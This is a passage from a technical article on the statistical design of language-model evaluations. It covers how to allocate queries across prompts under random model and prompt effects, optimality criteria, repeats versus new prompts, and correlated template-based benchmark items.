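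The floor disappears if the evaluator wants to estimate the tested model's own coefficients, because the error is then only Aε. Prus (2018) confirms in *Various Optimality Criteria for the Prediction of Individual Response Curves* that with a single unit, the designs that are best without random effects are also best for predicting that unit's own coefficients. With several units, the best prediction for each one also uses data from the others, and the optimal design can change.

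### Goals for which the weights stay the same

For c-optimality, the quantity to minimize becomes

cᵀM⁻¹c/B + cᵀDc

The second term doesn't contain the weights, so the best design is the same as for independent queries. The prompt-by-prompt check for c-optimality also stays the same, since it only compares how the first term responds to moving queries. A-optimality adds up the variances of the parameters, so its criterion gains the sum of the diagonal entries of D, which is also a constant. Every other criterion linear in the covariance matrix gains a constant as well. Schmelter, Benda and Schwabe, in *Some Curiosities in Optimal Designs for Random Slopes*, credit this result to Luoma (2000) and to Liski and colleagues (2002).

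The mean score is one of these cases. When each prompt has its own parameter, cᵀDc is the variance between models of the average success probability, and Neyman allocation remains optimal even if the differences between models vary from prompt to prompt.

An evaluator with a linear criterion can therefore choose the weights without knowing D. This is useful because no published study appears to have measured D for the regression coefficients of language models. Estimating D requires several models. The evaluator would compute the sample covariance of their fitted coefficients and subtract M⁻¹/B, just as sampling noise is subtracted from the variance of the pass rates in the pilot for ρ. The estimate affects the reported margin of error and the decision whether to test more models.

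The constant reduces the benefit of a good allocation. In the straight-line example, moving all the queries from an even spread to the two ends cut the standard error of the slope by 41%. With the variation between models included, the same move cuts it by only 21%, from 0.046 to 0.036.

All of this assumes the features can describe each model's deviation. Under the straight-line model, u changes the height and slope of the line, but it cannot make a model unusually good at medium difficulty and ordinary elsewhere. Freise and colleagues studied such deviations. In one example, people take tests at three equally spaced times, average ability follows a straight line, and each person deviates separately at each time. When these deviations are small, the D-optimal design splits the test items equally between the first and last times. As they grow, it moves toward 38% at each of those times and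 24% at the middle one. Deviations the line cannot capture act like prompt effects, which require a different correction.

### When D-optimality still gives the same answer

D-optimality minimizes the determinant of the whole covariance matrix, and the determinant of a sum is not the sum of the determinants. Suppose that only the intercept varies between models, with variance d, so D has d in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. Factoring out M⁻¹/B gives

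det(M⁻¹/B + D) = det(M⁻¹/B) · det(I + B·MD)

The matrix I + B·MD differs from the identity only in its first column, so its determinant is its top-left entry:

det(M⁻¹/B + D) = det(M⁻¹/B) · (1 + dB·M₁₁)

Here M₁₁ = Σ w_i/σ_i². If every prompt has the same noise variance σ², M₁₁ is 1/σ² for every design because the weights add up to one. The extra factor is then constant, so the D-optimal weights don't change. *On Optimal Designs in Random Intercept Models* (Schwabe and Schmelter, 2008) proves this for any set of features that includes an intercept, provided that all units follow the same plan. The G-optimal design also stays the same, because a random intercept adds d to the variance of every predicted score.

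With unequal noise, M₁₁ depends on the weights. Queries on prompts with little noise raise it, so the D-optimal design shifts toward noisier prompts. Cheng and Yue (2012), in *Optimal Designs in Random Intercept Model with Heteroscedastic Errors*, solve the case of a straight line. If the hardest and easiest prompts have noise variances σ_h² and σ_e², the optimal weights satisfy

w_h/w_e = √(1 + dB/σ_e²) / √(1 + dB/σ_h²)

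When dB is zero, each end gets half the queries. As dB grows, the ratio of queries between the two ends approaches σ_h/σ_e, which is the best allocation for estimating the slope alone. Variation between models then dominates the uncertainty about the line's height, so extra queries mainly improve the slope estimate.

Cheng and Yue's result requires the noise variance between the two ends to be no lower than the straight line joining its values at the ends. Pass/fail scores meet this condition if their success probabilities q lie on a line, because their variance, q(1 − q), is concave in q.

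In one published example, one end of the range has half the noise variance of the other. The less noisy end's optimal share of the observations falls from 50% toward 41% as the variation between units grows, but an even split always has a D-efficiency of at least 98.6%. The loss can be larger for AI evaluations, where a model may pass the easiest prompt 98% of the time and the hardest half the time. With 500 queries and a standard deviation of 3 points between models, the formula assigns 75% of the queries to the hardest prompt, and an even split has a D-efficiency of 90%.

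### Random slopes

If slopes vary between models, the D-optimal design can change even when the noise is equal. For example, if difficulty runs from 0 for the easiest prompt to 1 for the hardest, and models agree on the easiest prompt but differ in slope with variance d, the extra factor in the determinant is 1 + dB·M₂₂. When all queries go to the easiest and hardest prompts, M₂₂ is w/σ², where w is the share given to the hardest, so the factor depends on the design.

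Schmelter and colleagues derive the D-optimal share:

w = 1/(1 + √(1 + dB/σ²))

When the slope does not vary, w is 0.5. When d equals the noise variance, Prus (2020) calculates that w is 0.290 with five observations per unit and 0.232 with ten (*Equivalence theorems for compound design problems with application in mixed models*). The optimal weights therefore depend on the budget, unlike those for independent queries.

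G-optimality pulls the other way. The largest prediction variance is at the hard end, so it sends more queries there. Suppose the success probability on the hardest prompt has a standard deviation of 6 points between models, σ² is 0.2 and the budget is 500 queries. The standard errors for the population of models, in percentage points, are as follows:

| Design | Queries at easy end | Queries at hard end | Error at easy end | Error at hard end | Error of slope |
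|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 250 | 250 | 2.8 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| D-optimal | 380 | 120 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| G-optimal | 49 | 451 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 9.0 |

The G-optimal design is a poor choice here because it reduces the error at the hard end by only 0.2 points and more than doubles the error at the easy end. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that D- and G-optimality are equivalent for independent queries with equal noise, but here the two criteria lead to nearly opposite allocations. Schmelter and colleagues write in their abstract that using D-optimality in such models "appears to be doubtful", and in a 2006 talk Schwabe and Schmelter advised against both criteria when slopes are random. A linear criterion avoids the problem. For estimating the slope, the even split remains the best design.

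The shift also depends on where the models agree. If they agree at medium difficulty and differ equally at the easy and hard ends, the even split remains optimal under both criteria because of symmetry. Prus's 2018 paper finds the same split when the goal is to predict each unit's own line over a symmetric range, although it notes that D- and G-optimality are not equivalent in general.

An equivalence theorem for D-optimality survives in a modified form. For a single plan, Prus's 2020 result says that a design is optimal exactly when

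f_iᵀM⁻¹(M⁻¹ + BD)⁻¹M⁻¹f_i/σ_i² ≤ trace[(M⁻¹ + BD)⁻¹M⁻¹] for every prompt

With D = 0, this reduces to the earlier check that no d_i exceeds m. The right side is still the weighted average of the left sides. For the even split in the table, the left side is 2 at the easy end and 0.36 at the hard end, while the right side is 1.18. The even split fails the check because 2 exceeds 1.18, and moving queries to the easy end lowers the determinant. The proof again relies on the convexity of the logarithm of the determinant of M⁻¹ + BD as a function of M.

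### Several models with different plans

Evaluators often give expensive models fewer queries. If model j receives B_j queries with information matrix M_j per query, the covariance is

Cov(β̂) = [Σ_j (M_j⁻¹/B_j + D)⁻¹]⁻¹

When all models have the same plan, D comes out of the sum as a separate term and adds only a constant to a linear criterion. If the plans differ, D stays inside the inverses, so its contribution to even a linear criterion depends on the plans.

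Prus's 2020 paper proves equivalence theorems for criteria that depend on the designs of several groups at once, where a group consists of the units that share a plan. Because the criterion is jointly convex in the groups' information matrices, the evaluator can check optimality prompt by prompt within each group while holding the other groups' designs fixed. If all groups have the same number of observations and the same features, noise and D, the ordinary A- and c-optimal designs remain optimal for every group.

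With unequal numbers of observations, the best designs differ between groups. In one example, Prus uses A-optimality for a straight line on a scale from 0 to 1, with the intercept variance equal to the noise variance. Without random effects, 41.4% of the observations should go at the hard end. When one unit gets two observations and another gets eight, the best shares are 29.8% and 45.0%. But using 41.4% for both raises the criterion by only about 0.5%, so an evaluator can ignore the difference in shares.

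Random slopes have a larger effect. For the same two units, the D-optimal shares at the hard end are 72.5% and 18.1%, or about 1.45 observations in each unit. Repeating hard prompts on one unit mostly measures that unit's own slope, so the design places the same number of observations at the hard end for each unit and the rest at the easy end, where the units do not differ. A hard-end share of 29% for both units would have a D-efficiency of about 95%.

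The optimal design changes more when different models receive different treatments. Schwabe and Schmelter's 2008 paper considers units measured before and after receiving one of two treatments. For example, an AI researcher might fine-tune half of a set of models with one method and half with another. If the models start out identical, the D-optimal design puts a third of the queries before training, because both groups share one baseline. As the models' starting levels vary more, each model needs its own baseline, and the share of queries before training rises toward a half. Keeping it at a third lowers D-efficiency by at most 8%.

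The change is greater for the difference between the two methods, which is a linear criterion. If the starting models are identical, queries before training do not improve this comparison. If they differ enough that dB/σ² is above 1, the best share of queries to run before training is 1/2 − σ²/(2dB). With 100 queries per model, σ² = 0.2 and a standard deviation of 10 points between starting models (d = 0.01), dB/σ² is 5 and the share is 40%. Using those 40 queries on the baseline cuts the variance of the comparison by 44%, because the researcher can adjust for each model's starting performance.

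At the other extreme, each query goes to a different model. All scores are then independent, and the variance of a score is f_iᵀDf_i plus the sampling noise. *Optimality Regions for Designs in Multiple Linear Regression Models* (Grasshoff, Holling and colleagues, 2019) points out that the original Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem applies directly here. If slopes vary enough to make the extreme conditions very noisy, some of the optimal points can move inward from the ends. For a line on the scale from −1 to 1, this requires the slope variance to exceed the intercept variance and the sampling noise combined. That is unlikely with pass/fail scores, because their sampling noise is usually much larger than the variation between similar models.

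### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the difference between the average scores of models A and B on the same K prompts. Prompt difficulty that affects both models equally cancels, as in Wang's comparisons, but difficulty that affects them differently, called the model-by-prompt interaction, doesn't. If A is unusually good at geometry, the difference in average scores depends on how many geometry problems the benchmark contains.

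For a fixed set of prompts, the interaction is part of what the evaluator is measuring. If both models get n_i queries on prompt i, then

Variance of the difference = Σ (σ_iA² + σ_iB²)/(K²n_i)

This has the same form as the variance of one model's mean score, with σ_iA² + σ_iB² in place of σ_i². The best shared allocation is therefore Neyman allocation with the combined noise:

n_i ∝ √(σ_iA² + σ_iB²)

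When the estimate is meant to apply to new prompts, the spread of the true differences between the models adds a term that doesn't depend on the n_i, so the allocation stays the same.

Here is an example with four prompts and 100 queries for each model:

| Prompt | A's success probability | B's success probability | Queries for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 34 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 25 |
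| 3 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 11 |

The standard error of the difference is 4.3 points, compared with 4.6 when every prompt gets 25 queries. The allocation depends on how noisy the results on each prompt are, which may not match the size of the gap between the models. A prompt that A always passes and B always fails adds a lot to the difference, but repeating it adds no information.

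The common prompt effects cancel as long as both averages give each prompt the same weight, so the two models can receive different numbers of queries on a prompt. If an evaluator can divide all 200 queries freely, allocating them in proportion to σ_iA for A and σ_iB for B lowers the standard error to 4.1 points. Using the same allocation for both models is simpler, and it is necessary when a grader compares their answers side by side. The relevant noise is then the variance of the grader's verdict on a pair of answers.

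Running the models together can also cancel disturbances that affect both. If a busy server lowers every score by the same amount during one session, alternating between the models removes that shift from the difference between their scores. This works only if the disturbance affects both models equally, which is less likely when different companies host them.

If the evaluator compares two training methods using one model trained by each, the model effects don't cancel, and they add 2ω² to the variance of the difference. If ω, the standard deviation between models trained the same way, is 3 points, the standard error in the four-prompt example rises from 4.3 points to 6.0, and it stays above 4.2 however many queries the evaluator adds.

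Training several models with each method reduces this term. Prus (2018), in *Optimal Designs in Multiple Group Random Coefficient Regression Models*, derives how many units should receive a treatment and how many should serve as controls. If the treatment's effect varies between units, the treated group is more variable and should be larger. The best group sizes are proportional to the standard deviation of the units' average scores in each group. This is Neyman allocation applied to models instead of queries. For example, suppose each model gets 100 queries with σ² = 0.2, untreated models differ by a standard deviation of 3 points, and the treatment's effect adds variation with a standard deviation of 4 points. About 55% of the models should receive the treatment.

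## Correcting the allocation when repeats share a prompt effect

A prompt effect is shared by all of a model's answers to one prompt, so it averages out over different prompts but not over repeats of the same one. The best allocation therefore depends on how many different prompts it covers. A model effect shifts all of the model's answers together, so moving queries between prompts doesn't reduce it.

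This matters when the target goes beyond the prompts at hand. An example is a regression line that predicts scores on new prompts of a given difficulty:

score = f_iᵀβ + prompt effect + sampling noise

The prompt effect is now the prompt's deviation from the line. We assume that these deviations are independent, with variance τ², and that all prompts have the same noise variance σ².

### What n queries on one prompt are worth

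Averaging n answers to one prompt divides the noise variance by n and leaves the prompt effect as it was, so the average has variance τ² + σ²/n. A single answer has variance τ² + σ². Information is the inverse of variance, so in units of a single query, n queries on one prompt are worth

g(n) = (τ² + σ²)/(τ² + σ²/n) = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the same effective sample size per prompt as before, with its limit of 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.744, the median that Zhou and colleagues measured on coding problems, the values are:

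| Queries on one prompt | 1 | 2 | 5 | 50 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth in single queries | 1 | 1.15 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.34 |

The second query adds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) = 0.147 of what the first provided, and the third adds only 0.059.

*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to decide how to score candidate versions of a model during fine-tuning. It estimates ρ for ten small open models from groups of four answers to the same mathematics problem at temperature 1. The estimates ranged from 0.03 to 0.67, so four answers were worth between 3.7 and 1.3 independent ones. The highest was for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose four answers were all correct or all wrong in 73% of groups, compared with the 20% expected under independence. The lowest were for models that solved only 1% to 3% of the problems.

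An evaluator can use g(n) without separating prompt effects from call dependence, because the formula uses the total correlation, which a pilot estimates.

However, the features change the relevant ρ. The 0.744 comes from raw scores, and a regression line explains part of the variation between prompts. If difficulty ratings explained half of that variation, ρ would fall to 0.372/(0.372 + 0.256) = 0.59. The evaluator should therefore estimate τ² from the deviations around the fitted line.

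### An equivalence condition that still works

With prompt effects, the information matrix is

M = Σ g(n_i) f_i f_iᵀ

in units where a single query has variance 1. The value of one more query on a prompt is now the slope of g:

g′(n) = (1 − ρ)/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)²

This slope falls as n rises, so g is concave. The prompt-by-prompt average of two allocations has at least as much information as the average of their two matrices, meaning no combination of parameters has a larger variance than it would under that average matrix. Since log det is concave and never falls when information is added, log det M is a concave function of the n_i. An allocation is therefore the best overall if no small shift of queries improves it.

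Adding a small fraction of a query to prompt i raises log det M at the rate g′(n_i) f_iᵀM⁻¹f_i. If two queried prompts had different rates, moving queries from the lower to the higher would help. This gives the modified equivalence condition: **an allocation is D-optimal exactly when g′(n_i) f_iᵀM⁻¹f_i is equal on all queried prompts and no larger on the rest.**

Freise and colleagues prove a more general version of this condition for people tested at several times, where a person's deviations at different times can be correlated. Their condition reduces to this one when the deviations are independent. For c-optimality, the same argument works with (f_iᵀM⁻¹c)² in place of f_iᵀM⁻¹f_i. If the noise differs between prompts, M becomes Σ n_i f_i f_iᵀ/(n_iτ² + σ_i²), and σ_i²/(n_iτ² + σ_i²)² replaces g′(n_i).

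With equal noise, solving the condition for n_i gives a simple rule:

n_i = κ√(f_iᵀM⁻¹f_i) − σ²/τ²

Prompts for which the right side is negative get no queries, and κ is the number that makes the n_i sum to B. Since M depends on the n_i, the evaluator starts with equal n_i, applies the rule, recomputes M, and repeats until the n_i stop changing.

Suppose there is one prompt at each of the five difficulties −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the budget is 100 queries. With 20 queries each, f_iᵀM⁻¹f_i is proportional to 1 + 2x², as it was under independence. At ρ = 0.744, σ²/τ² is 0.34, and the rule assigns 25.1 queries to each end, 17.7 to each of ±0.5 and 14.4 to the middle. A second round barely changes these numbers. The table compares this allocation with the best ones for smaller correlations, using whole numbers for the queries:

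| ρ | Best allocation, from easiest to hardest | D-efficiency of 50 at each end | D-efficiency of 20 on each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50, 0, 0, 0, 50 | 100% | 71% |
| 0.05 | 29, 16, 10, 16, 29 | 77% | 96% |
| 0.744 | 25, 18, 14, 18, 25 | 57% | 99.9% |

A correlation of 0.05 is enough to make equal allocation better than the classical optimum. At 0.744, one query on each of the five prompts gives a larger determinant than any number of queries on the two end prompts (12.5 compared with at most 7.2). The evaluator can therefore use the D-efficiencies to compare amounts of information, but no longer to work out how many queries a better design would save.

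Freise and colleagues also found that equal allocation does better as prompt effects grow relative to noise. They computed optimal designs for two kinds of learning curve with seven test times. Equal allocation was at least 72% efficient for one kind and 79% for the other in every setting they tried.

### What the standard theory loses

Because g is curved, M is no longer linear in the weights. Chau and colleagues point out that their R package therefore can't pass the design problem to its solver in the standard form. For models with a random intercept per group, the package replaces M with a linear approximation around the current weights, solves the approximate problem, moves the weights part of the way toward the solution and repeats. An evaluator can treat each prompt as a group. The weights in the paper's formula add up to one, so an evaluator with B queries needs to multiply the variance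 ratio τ²/σ² by B.

The bound m also no longer applies to every design. With independent queries, g′ is 1 everywhere and the condition requires f_iᵀM⁻¹f_i to be at most m/B, which is the original check in different units. With prompt effects, Σ g(n_i) f_iᵀM⁻¹f_i still equals m, but the condition uses Σ n_i g′(n_i) f_iᵀM⁻¹f_i instead. This second sum is smaller than m because g is concave and starts at zero, which makes n g′(n) less than g(n). For the best allocation at ρ = 0.744, it is 0.03, while m is 2. The evaluator has to compute this sum from each design.

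A design can still prove its own quality, though. Write s_i for the rate g′(n_i) f_iᵀM⁻¹f_i. By the same tangent argument as for independent queries, any other allocation v of the same budget satisfies

log det M(v) − log det M(n) ≤ B·(largest s_i) − Σ n_i s_i

For 20 queries on each of the five prompts, the right side is 0.017. With m = 2, the D-efficiency is therefore at least exp(−0.017/2) ≈ 99.2%. The true value is 99.9%, but the evaluator can compute the bound without finding the optimum.

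The third loss is that the best weights now depend on the budget. With one prompt at each of the five difficulties, splitting the queries between the two ends is optimal only while Bτ²/σ² is at most 0.53. Freise and colleagues derive a limit of 0.83 for three equally spaced conditions. At ρ = 0.05, a budget of ten queries is just within the limit for five prompts, so all ten should go to the ends. With 100 queries, the ends should get only 58. Early queries mostly reduce sampling noise, but once that noise is small, the prompt effects dominate and the remaining queries are more useful on the prompts in between.

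Correlation also spreads the design across more prompts. With independent queries, an optimal design for fitting a straight line needs at most four distinct points, but both correlated cases in the table use all five.

### Repeats or new prompts

All these losses come from repeating the same prompt. Suppose the evaluator can instead find or write as many prompts of each difficulty as needed. The classical design for a straight line puts 50 of 100 queries at each end, and there are two ways to do that:

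- Fifty repeats of one prompt at each end provide 1.33 units of information per end.
- One query on each of fifty different prompts at each end provides 50 units per end.

The repeats provide 2.7% of the information about the slope that different prompts would. If a single score has a total variance of 0.24, the standard error of the slope is 0.30 with repeats and 0.049 with different prompts.

If every query uses a new prompt, no two scores share a prompt effect, so the scores are independent, each with variance τ² + σ². M is again linear in the number of queries at each difficulty, and the original equivalence theorem applies without changes, including the bound m and the independence from the budget. Grasshoff and colleagues applied the theorem for the same reason when each query goes to a different model. The classical weights therefore remain optimal when replication means using new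 prompts with the same features. They also remain optimal if every prompt gets the same number of repeats R, because M is then g(R) times the matrix for single queries, and a constant factor doesn't change which design is best.

For pass/fail scores, using each prompt once also lets the evaluator compute the design without knowing ρ. At a difficulty where the model passes a fraction p of prompts, a single score has variance p(1 − p), regardless of how much of it comes from the prompt effect and how much from sampling noise.

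New prompts give the full benefit only if they are new questions. Jo and Wilson generate several phrasings of each benchmark question and treat the phrasings of one question as a cluster. A rephrased question is a partial repeat because it shares the original's difficulty but not the effect of its wording. Suppose the correlation of 0.744 consists of 0.60 from the question and 0.144 from its wording. A second query with the same wording then adds 0.147 times as much information as a query on a new question, while one with new wording adds (1 − 0.60)/(1 + 0.60) = 0.25 times as much.

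### When the supply of prompts is limited

Most benchmarks have more than one prompt at each difficulty, but not an unlimited supply. Suppose there are 20 prompts at each of the five difficulties and the budget is again 100 queries, enough to query every prompt once. Any query moved from the middle difficulties to the easiest or hardest would then be a repeat, because every prompt there already has one query. Such a move would improve the design if repeated samples were independent.

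With one query per prompt, M has 100 and 50 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This makes f_iᵀM⁻¹f_i equal to 0.01 for a middle prompt and 0.03 for an end prompt. Taking away the only query on a middle prompt loses one unit of information, valued at 0.01. Repeating an end prompt gains (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) units, valued at 0.03 each. The move pays when

3(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) > 1

which means that ρ is below 0.5. (Allowing for the small change in M caused by the move itself lowers the threshold to 0.498.) At ρ = 0.744, the gain is only 0.44 of the loss.

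When ρ is at least 0.5, one query per prompt is the D-optimal allocation of the 100 queries, even among whole-number allocations. By the tangent argument, switching to any other allocation changes log det M by at most the sum of the gains from repeats and the losses from omitted prompts. Each repeat adds at most 0.03(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) to that sum, which is no more than 0.01 when ρ ≥ 0.5, and each omitted prompt subtracts at least 0.01. There are as many repeats as omitted prompts, so the sum can't be positive.

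For lower correlations, the same method gives these D-optimal allocations:

| ρ | Queries at each of ±1 | Queries at each of ±0.5 | Queries at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.5 or more | 20 | 20 | 20 |

At ρ = 0.2, every end prompt gets two queries, half of the prompts at ±0.5 get one, and the middle prompts get none. At ρ = 0.1, the 20 prompts at each end are enough to keep the classical weights optimal. Using the classical weights at ρ = 0.744 would reduce D-efficiency to 67%.

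The ρ in this table is the correlation between repeats that remains after fitting the line. If ρ starts at 0.744, the difficulty ratings would have to explain about two-thirds of the variance between prompts to bring it down to 0.5. An evaluator whose ratings explain less than that should query every available prompt once before repeating any.

If only the slope matters, however, moving the 20 queries from the middle prompts to the ends helps at any ρ below 1, because middle prompts have x = 0 and provide no information about the slope. At ρ = 0.744, using those queries to repeat existing end prompts raises the information about the slope by 6%, compared with 40% for using them on 20 new end prompts.

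### How many repeats when new prompts cost money

A new prompt can cost much more than a query. Someone may have to write it, check that it has a correct answer and build an automatic test for it. Let c_p be the cost of a new prompt and c_g the cost of one query. With R queries on each of K prompts, the total cost is C = K(c_p + Rc_g), and the average score over the prompts has variance (τ² + σ²/R)/K. Substituting K = C/(c_p + Rc_g) gives

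Variance = (c_p + Rc_g)(τ² + σ²/R)/C = (c_pτ² + c_gσ² + Rc_gτ² + c_pσ²/R)/C

Only the last two terms depend on R. More repeats raise the first of these, because they leave less money for new prompts, and lower the second by reducing the noise on each prompt. Setting the derivative to zero gives

R* = √(σ²c_p/(τ²c_g))

If a new prompt uses no budget beyond its queries, c_p is zero and the variance is (Rτ² + σ²)c_g/C. For any ρ above zero, this rises with every repeat, so one query per prompt is best. A new prompt reduces sampling noise as much as a repeat does, and it also helps average out the prompt effects.

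At ρ = 0.744, the formula becomes R* = 0.59√(c_p/c_g). R has to be a whole number, and comparing the variances for R = 1 and R = 2 shows that a second query pays only if

c_p/c_g > 2ρ/(1 − ρ)

which is 5.8 here. Zhou and colleagues, who derive R* for code evaluation, put the break-even point at about 3.5. They treat R as continuous and use a slightly lower estimate of σ²/τ².

The table shows how much a poor choice of R costs when the total spending stays the same:

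| Cost of a new prompt, in queries | Best R | Extra variance with R = 1 | Extra variance with R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 139% |
| 10 | 2 | 5% | 14% |
| 100 | 6 | 21% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | about 18 | 30% | 4% |

Using too few repeats does limited harm, since even R = 1 multiplies the variance by at most 1/ρ, a 34% increase, however much of the budget each new prompt uses. Using too many can waste most of the budget when new prompts use little of it. The variance changes slowly around R*, so a rough estimate of how much each new prompt uses is enough. In Zhou and colleagues' calculation, five repeats are optimal when adding a problem uses as much of the budget as about 88 queries. Using five would widen the confidence interval by only 1.3% if the true figure were ten times as large, and by 9% if it were a tenth as large.

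These calculations assume that every prompt costs the same and every query costs the same. Zhou and colleagues call R* illustrative because real costs vary between problems and models.

Kulkarni and colleagues have thousands of training problems available and use one answer per problem. A repeat would save only the reprocessing of the problem text, which is at most 512 of the 1,536 tokens in a sequence. At that maximum, if input tokens cost as much as output tokens, c_p/c_g would be 0.5 and a second answer would be worthwhile whenever ρ was below 0.2, as it was for six of their ten models. If input tokens cost a fifth as much, the threshold would fall to 0.05, and a single answer would be best for all but one model.

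If σ²/τ² and the costs are the same at every difficulty, the evaluator can choose the number of repeats and the weights across difficulties separately. The evaluator first computes R* and then uses the classical weights to divide the prompts among the difficulties. If the ratio or the costs vary with difficulty, each difficulty has its own R*. For example, prompts that the model always passes or always fails need no repeats, while prompts with success probabilities near one-half may need several.

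Evaluators also sometimes run repeats to learn how large the noise is. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) show that one run per task can give the exact score for a planned set of runs but leave the evaluator unable to tell how precise that score is.

### Why the plain mean keeps Neyman allocation

Prompt effects change the best allocation for fitting a regression line, but not for estimating the plain mean over a set in which every prompt gets at least one query. In the regression, the best estimator gives more weight to prompts with more queries, so the allocation determines how much each prompt effect influences the estimate. The plain mean gives each of the K prompts a weight of 1/K however many queries it gets, so reallocating queries changes only the sampling noise.

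Neyman allocation, which sets n_i proportional to σ_i, therefore remains best both for these prompts and for a wider pool. Repeating a noisy prompt can be worthwhile here even when ρ is high, because answers to other prompts cannot replace its term in the mean.

Full coverage is essential. If the evaluator queries only M of a benchmark's N₀ prompts, chosen at random, differences between prompts count as error again. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* gives the added variance as (1 − M/N₀)S²/M, where S² is the variance of the true values across the benchmark. Suppose an evaluator has 100 queries for a benchmark of 100 prompts, with τ² = 0.179 for the variance between prompts and σ² = 0.061 for the noise. These are the standard errors for the benchmark's average:

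| Prompts queried | Queries on each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.5 points |
| 50 | 2 | 4.9 points |
| 20 | 5 | 8.8 points |

Sampling noise contributes the same amount of error in all three rows because the total number of queries is the same. The rest of the error comes from the prompts the evaluator skipped. The evaluator should therefore query every prompt once, then use Neyman allocation to divide the remaining queries.

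Replacing the plain mean with a precision-weighted one can introduce bias. When the target is a wider pool, precision weighting gives each prompt a weight of 1/(τ² + σ_i²/n_i), so noisier prompts count less. But for pass/fail scores, σ_i² = q_i(1 − q_i), so the weights depend on the success probabilities being averaged. Suppose the model passes half of the prompts every time and each of the others 50% of the time. The true average is 75%, but with five queries per prompt and the correct variances, the weighted mean would center on 82%. The plain mean does not have this bias. A regression can avoid it by using the average noise variance at each difficulty instead of a separate σ_i² for each prompt.

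A fixed set can also consist of answers that a model has to grade. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) studies an AI judge whose scores vary when it grades the same prompt and response repeatedly. The method divides B judgments among K such pairs by estimating the variance σ_i² of each pair's scores and giving more judgments to pairs with higher variance. Its bound on the largest error for any pair is proportional to √(Σσ_i²/B), up to logarithmic factors. The bound contains no τ² because the method estimates a separate score for each pair and doesn't predict scores for new ones. Since the goal is to minimize the largest error, the ideal allocation is the worst-prompt rule, proportional to σ_i².

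## Allocating across prompts that resemble one another

Benchmark authors often write one problem and generate many versions of it by changing the names and numbers, or take many tasks from one software project. A model that struggles with the original usually struggles with its versions too, so related prompts have correlated prompt effects. An evaluator who assumes independent prompt effects would treat ten versions of each of ten problems as 100 unrelated problems.

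### The cost of shared templates

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this cost on GSM-Symbolic, a set of grade-school mathematics templates that each generate many variants. A small open model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, attempted 20 variants of each of 250 templates 64 times. Qiu then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems, with 16 attempts at each, and recorded how much the average score varied from draw to draw:

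| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of a 95% interval that assumes independent problems |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The interval is about 13.5 points wide in every row because its formula doesn't account for which problems share a template. Going from five to ten variants per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

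Qiu also tested whether a pilot could predict the loss. Templates derived from 15 other questions gave a correlation of 0.74 between the scores of two problems from one template. The design effect, applied to problems within a template instead of repeats within a prompt, predicts that concentrating 100 problems on ten templates multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.77. The measured ratio on held-out questions was 3.52. Most of the gap arises because the comparison set of 100 templates uses much of the supply (40 of 85 templates at the easiest level), which makes it unusually precise. Correcting for these finite pools raised the prediction to 3.49. Both figures are medians over 20 ways of splitting the questions, and predictions for single splits were off by −13% to +16%.

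Tasks from the same software project are far less correlated. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 repositories, and the correlation within a repository was 0.037. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories raised the standard deviation from 7.1 points to 9.0, so they gave about the same precision as 26 randomly chosen tasks. Task difficulty explained much of this small effect. Once Qiu accounted for how often other systems solved each task, the median correlation within a repository fell from 0.034 to 0.012.

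Difficulty and subject belong among the features, so an evaluator should estimate the correlation that remains after fitting them. Qiu's results on MATH-500 show why. Grouping problems by subject and level gave a correlation of 0.40, and the formula predicted the extra variation fairly well (a predicted ratio of 3.14, against a measured 2.87). But the variation arose because the draws differed in their mix of subjects and levels, and it disappeared when every draw had the same mix.

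The correction fails for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. After Qiu widened the intervals using the pilot's correlation, they covered the true pass@1 score 93% of the time with ten templates, but the true pass@16 score only 76%. The pilot's estimates of the pass@16 correlation ranged from 0 to 0.61 across splits. Pass@16 is also a nonlinear function of the success probability, so the linear theory in the rest of this section doesn't apply to it directly.

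An evaluator who can choose the problems should spread them over as many templates as possible. If the prompts are already fixed, the evaluator only has to decide how many queries each prompt gets.

### A covariance matrix for prompt effects

Let ȳ_i be the average of the n_i responses to prompt i. As before, it equals f_iᵀβ plus a prompt effect plus averaged sampling noise, but now the prompt effects can have any covariance matrix T. The averages then have covariance matrix

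V = T + diag(σ_i²/n_i)

where diag(…) is a matrix with the listed values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For prompts built from templates, T has τ² on the diagonal, τ_T² for each pair of prompts from one template, and zeros for all other pairs. The template variance τ_T² is the part of τ² that a whole template shares.

If F is the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors, the information matrix is

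M = FᵀV⁻¹F

It belongs to generalized least squares, which weights the averages by V⁻¹ and is the best linear unbiased estimator when T is known. (M here describes the whole budget, not one query.)

The earlier kinds of correlation are special cases. Independent prompt effects give T = τ²I, where I is the identity matrix, and recover the effective sample size g(n). A model effect on the regression coefficients gives T = FDFᵀ. Dependence between calls, with correlation r, adds rσ_i² to the diagonal of T and replaces σ_i² with (1 − r)σ_i².

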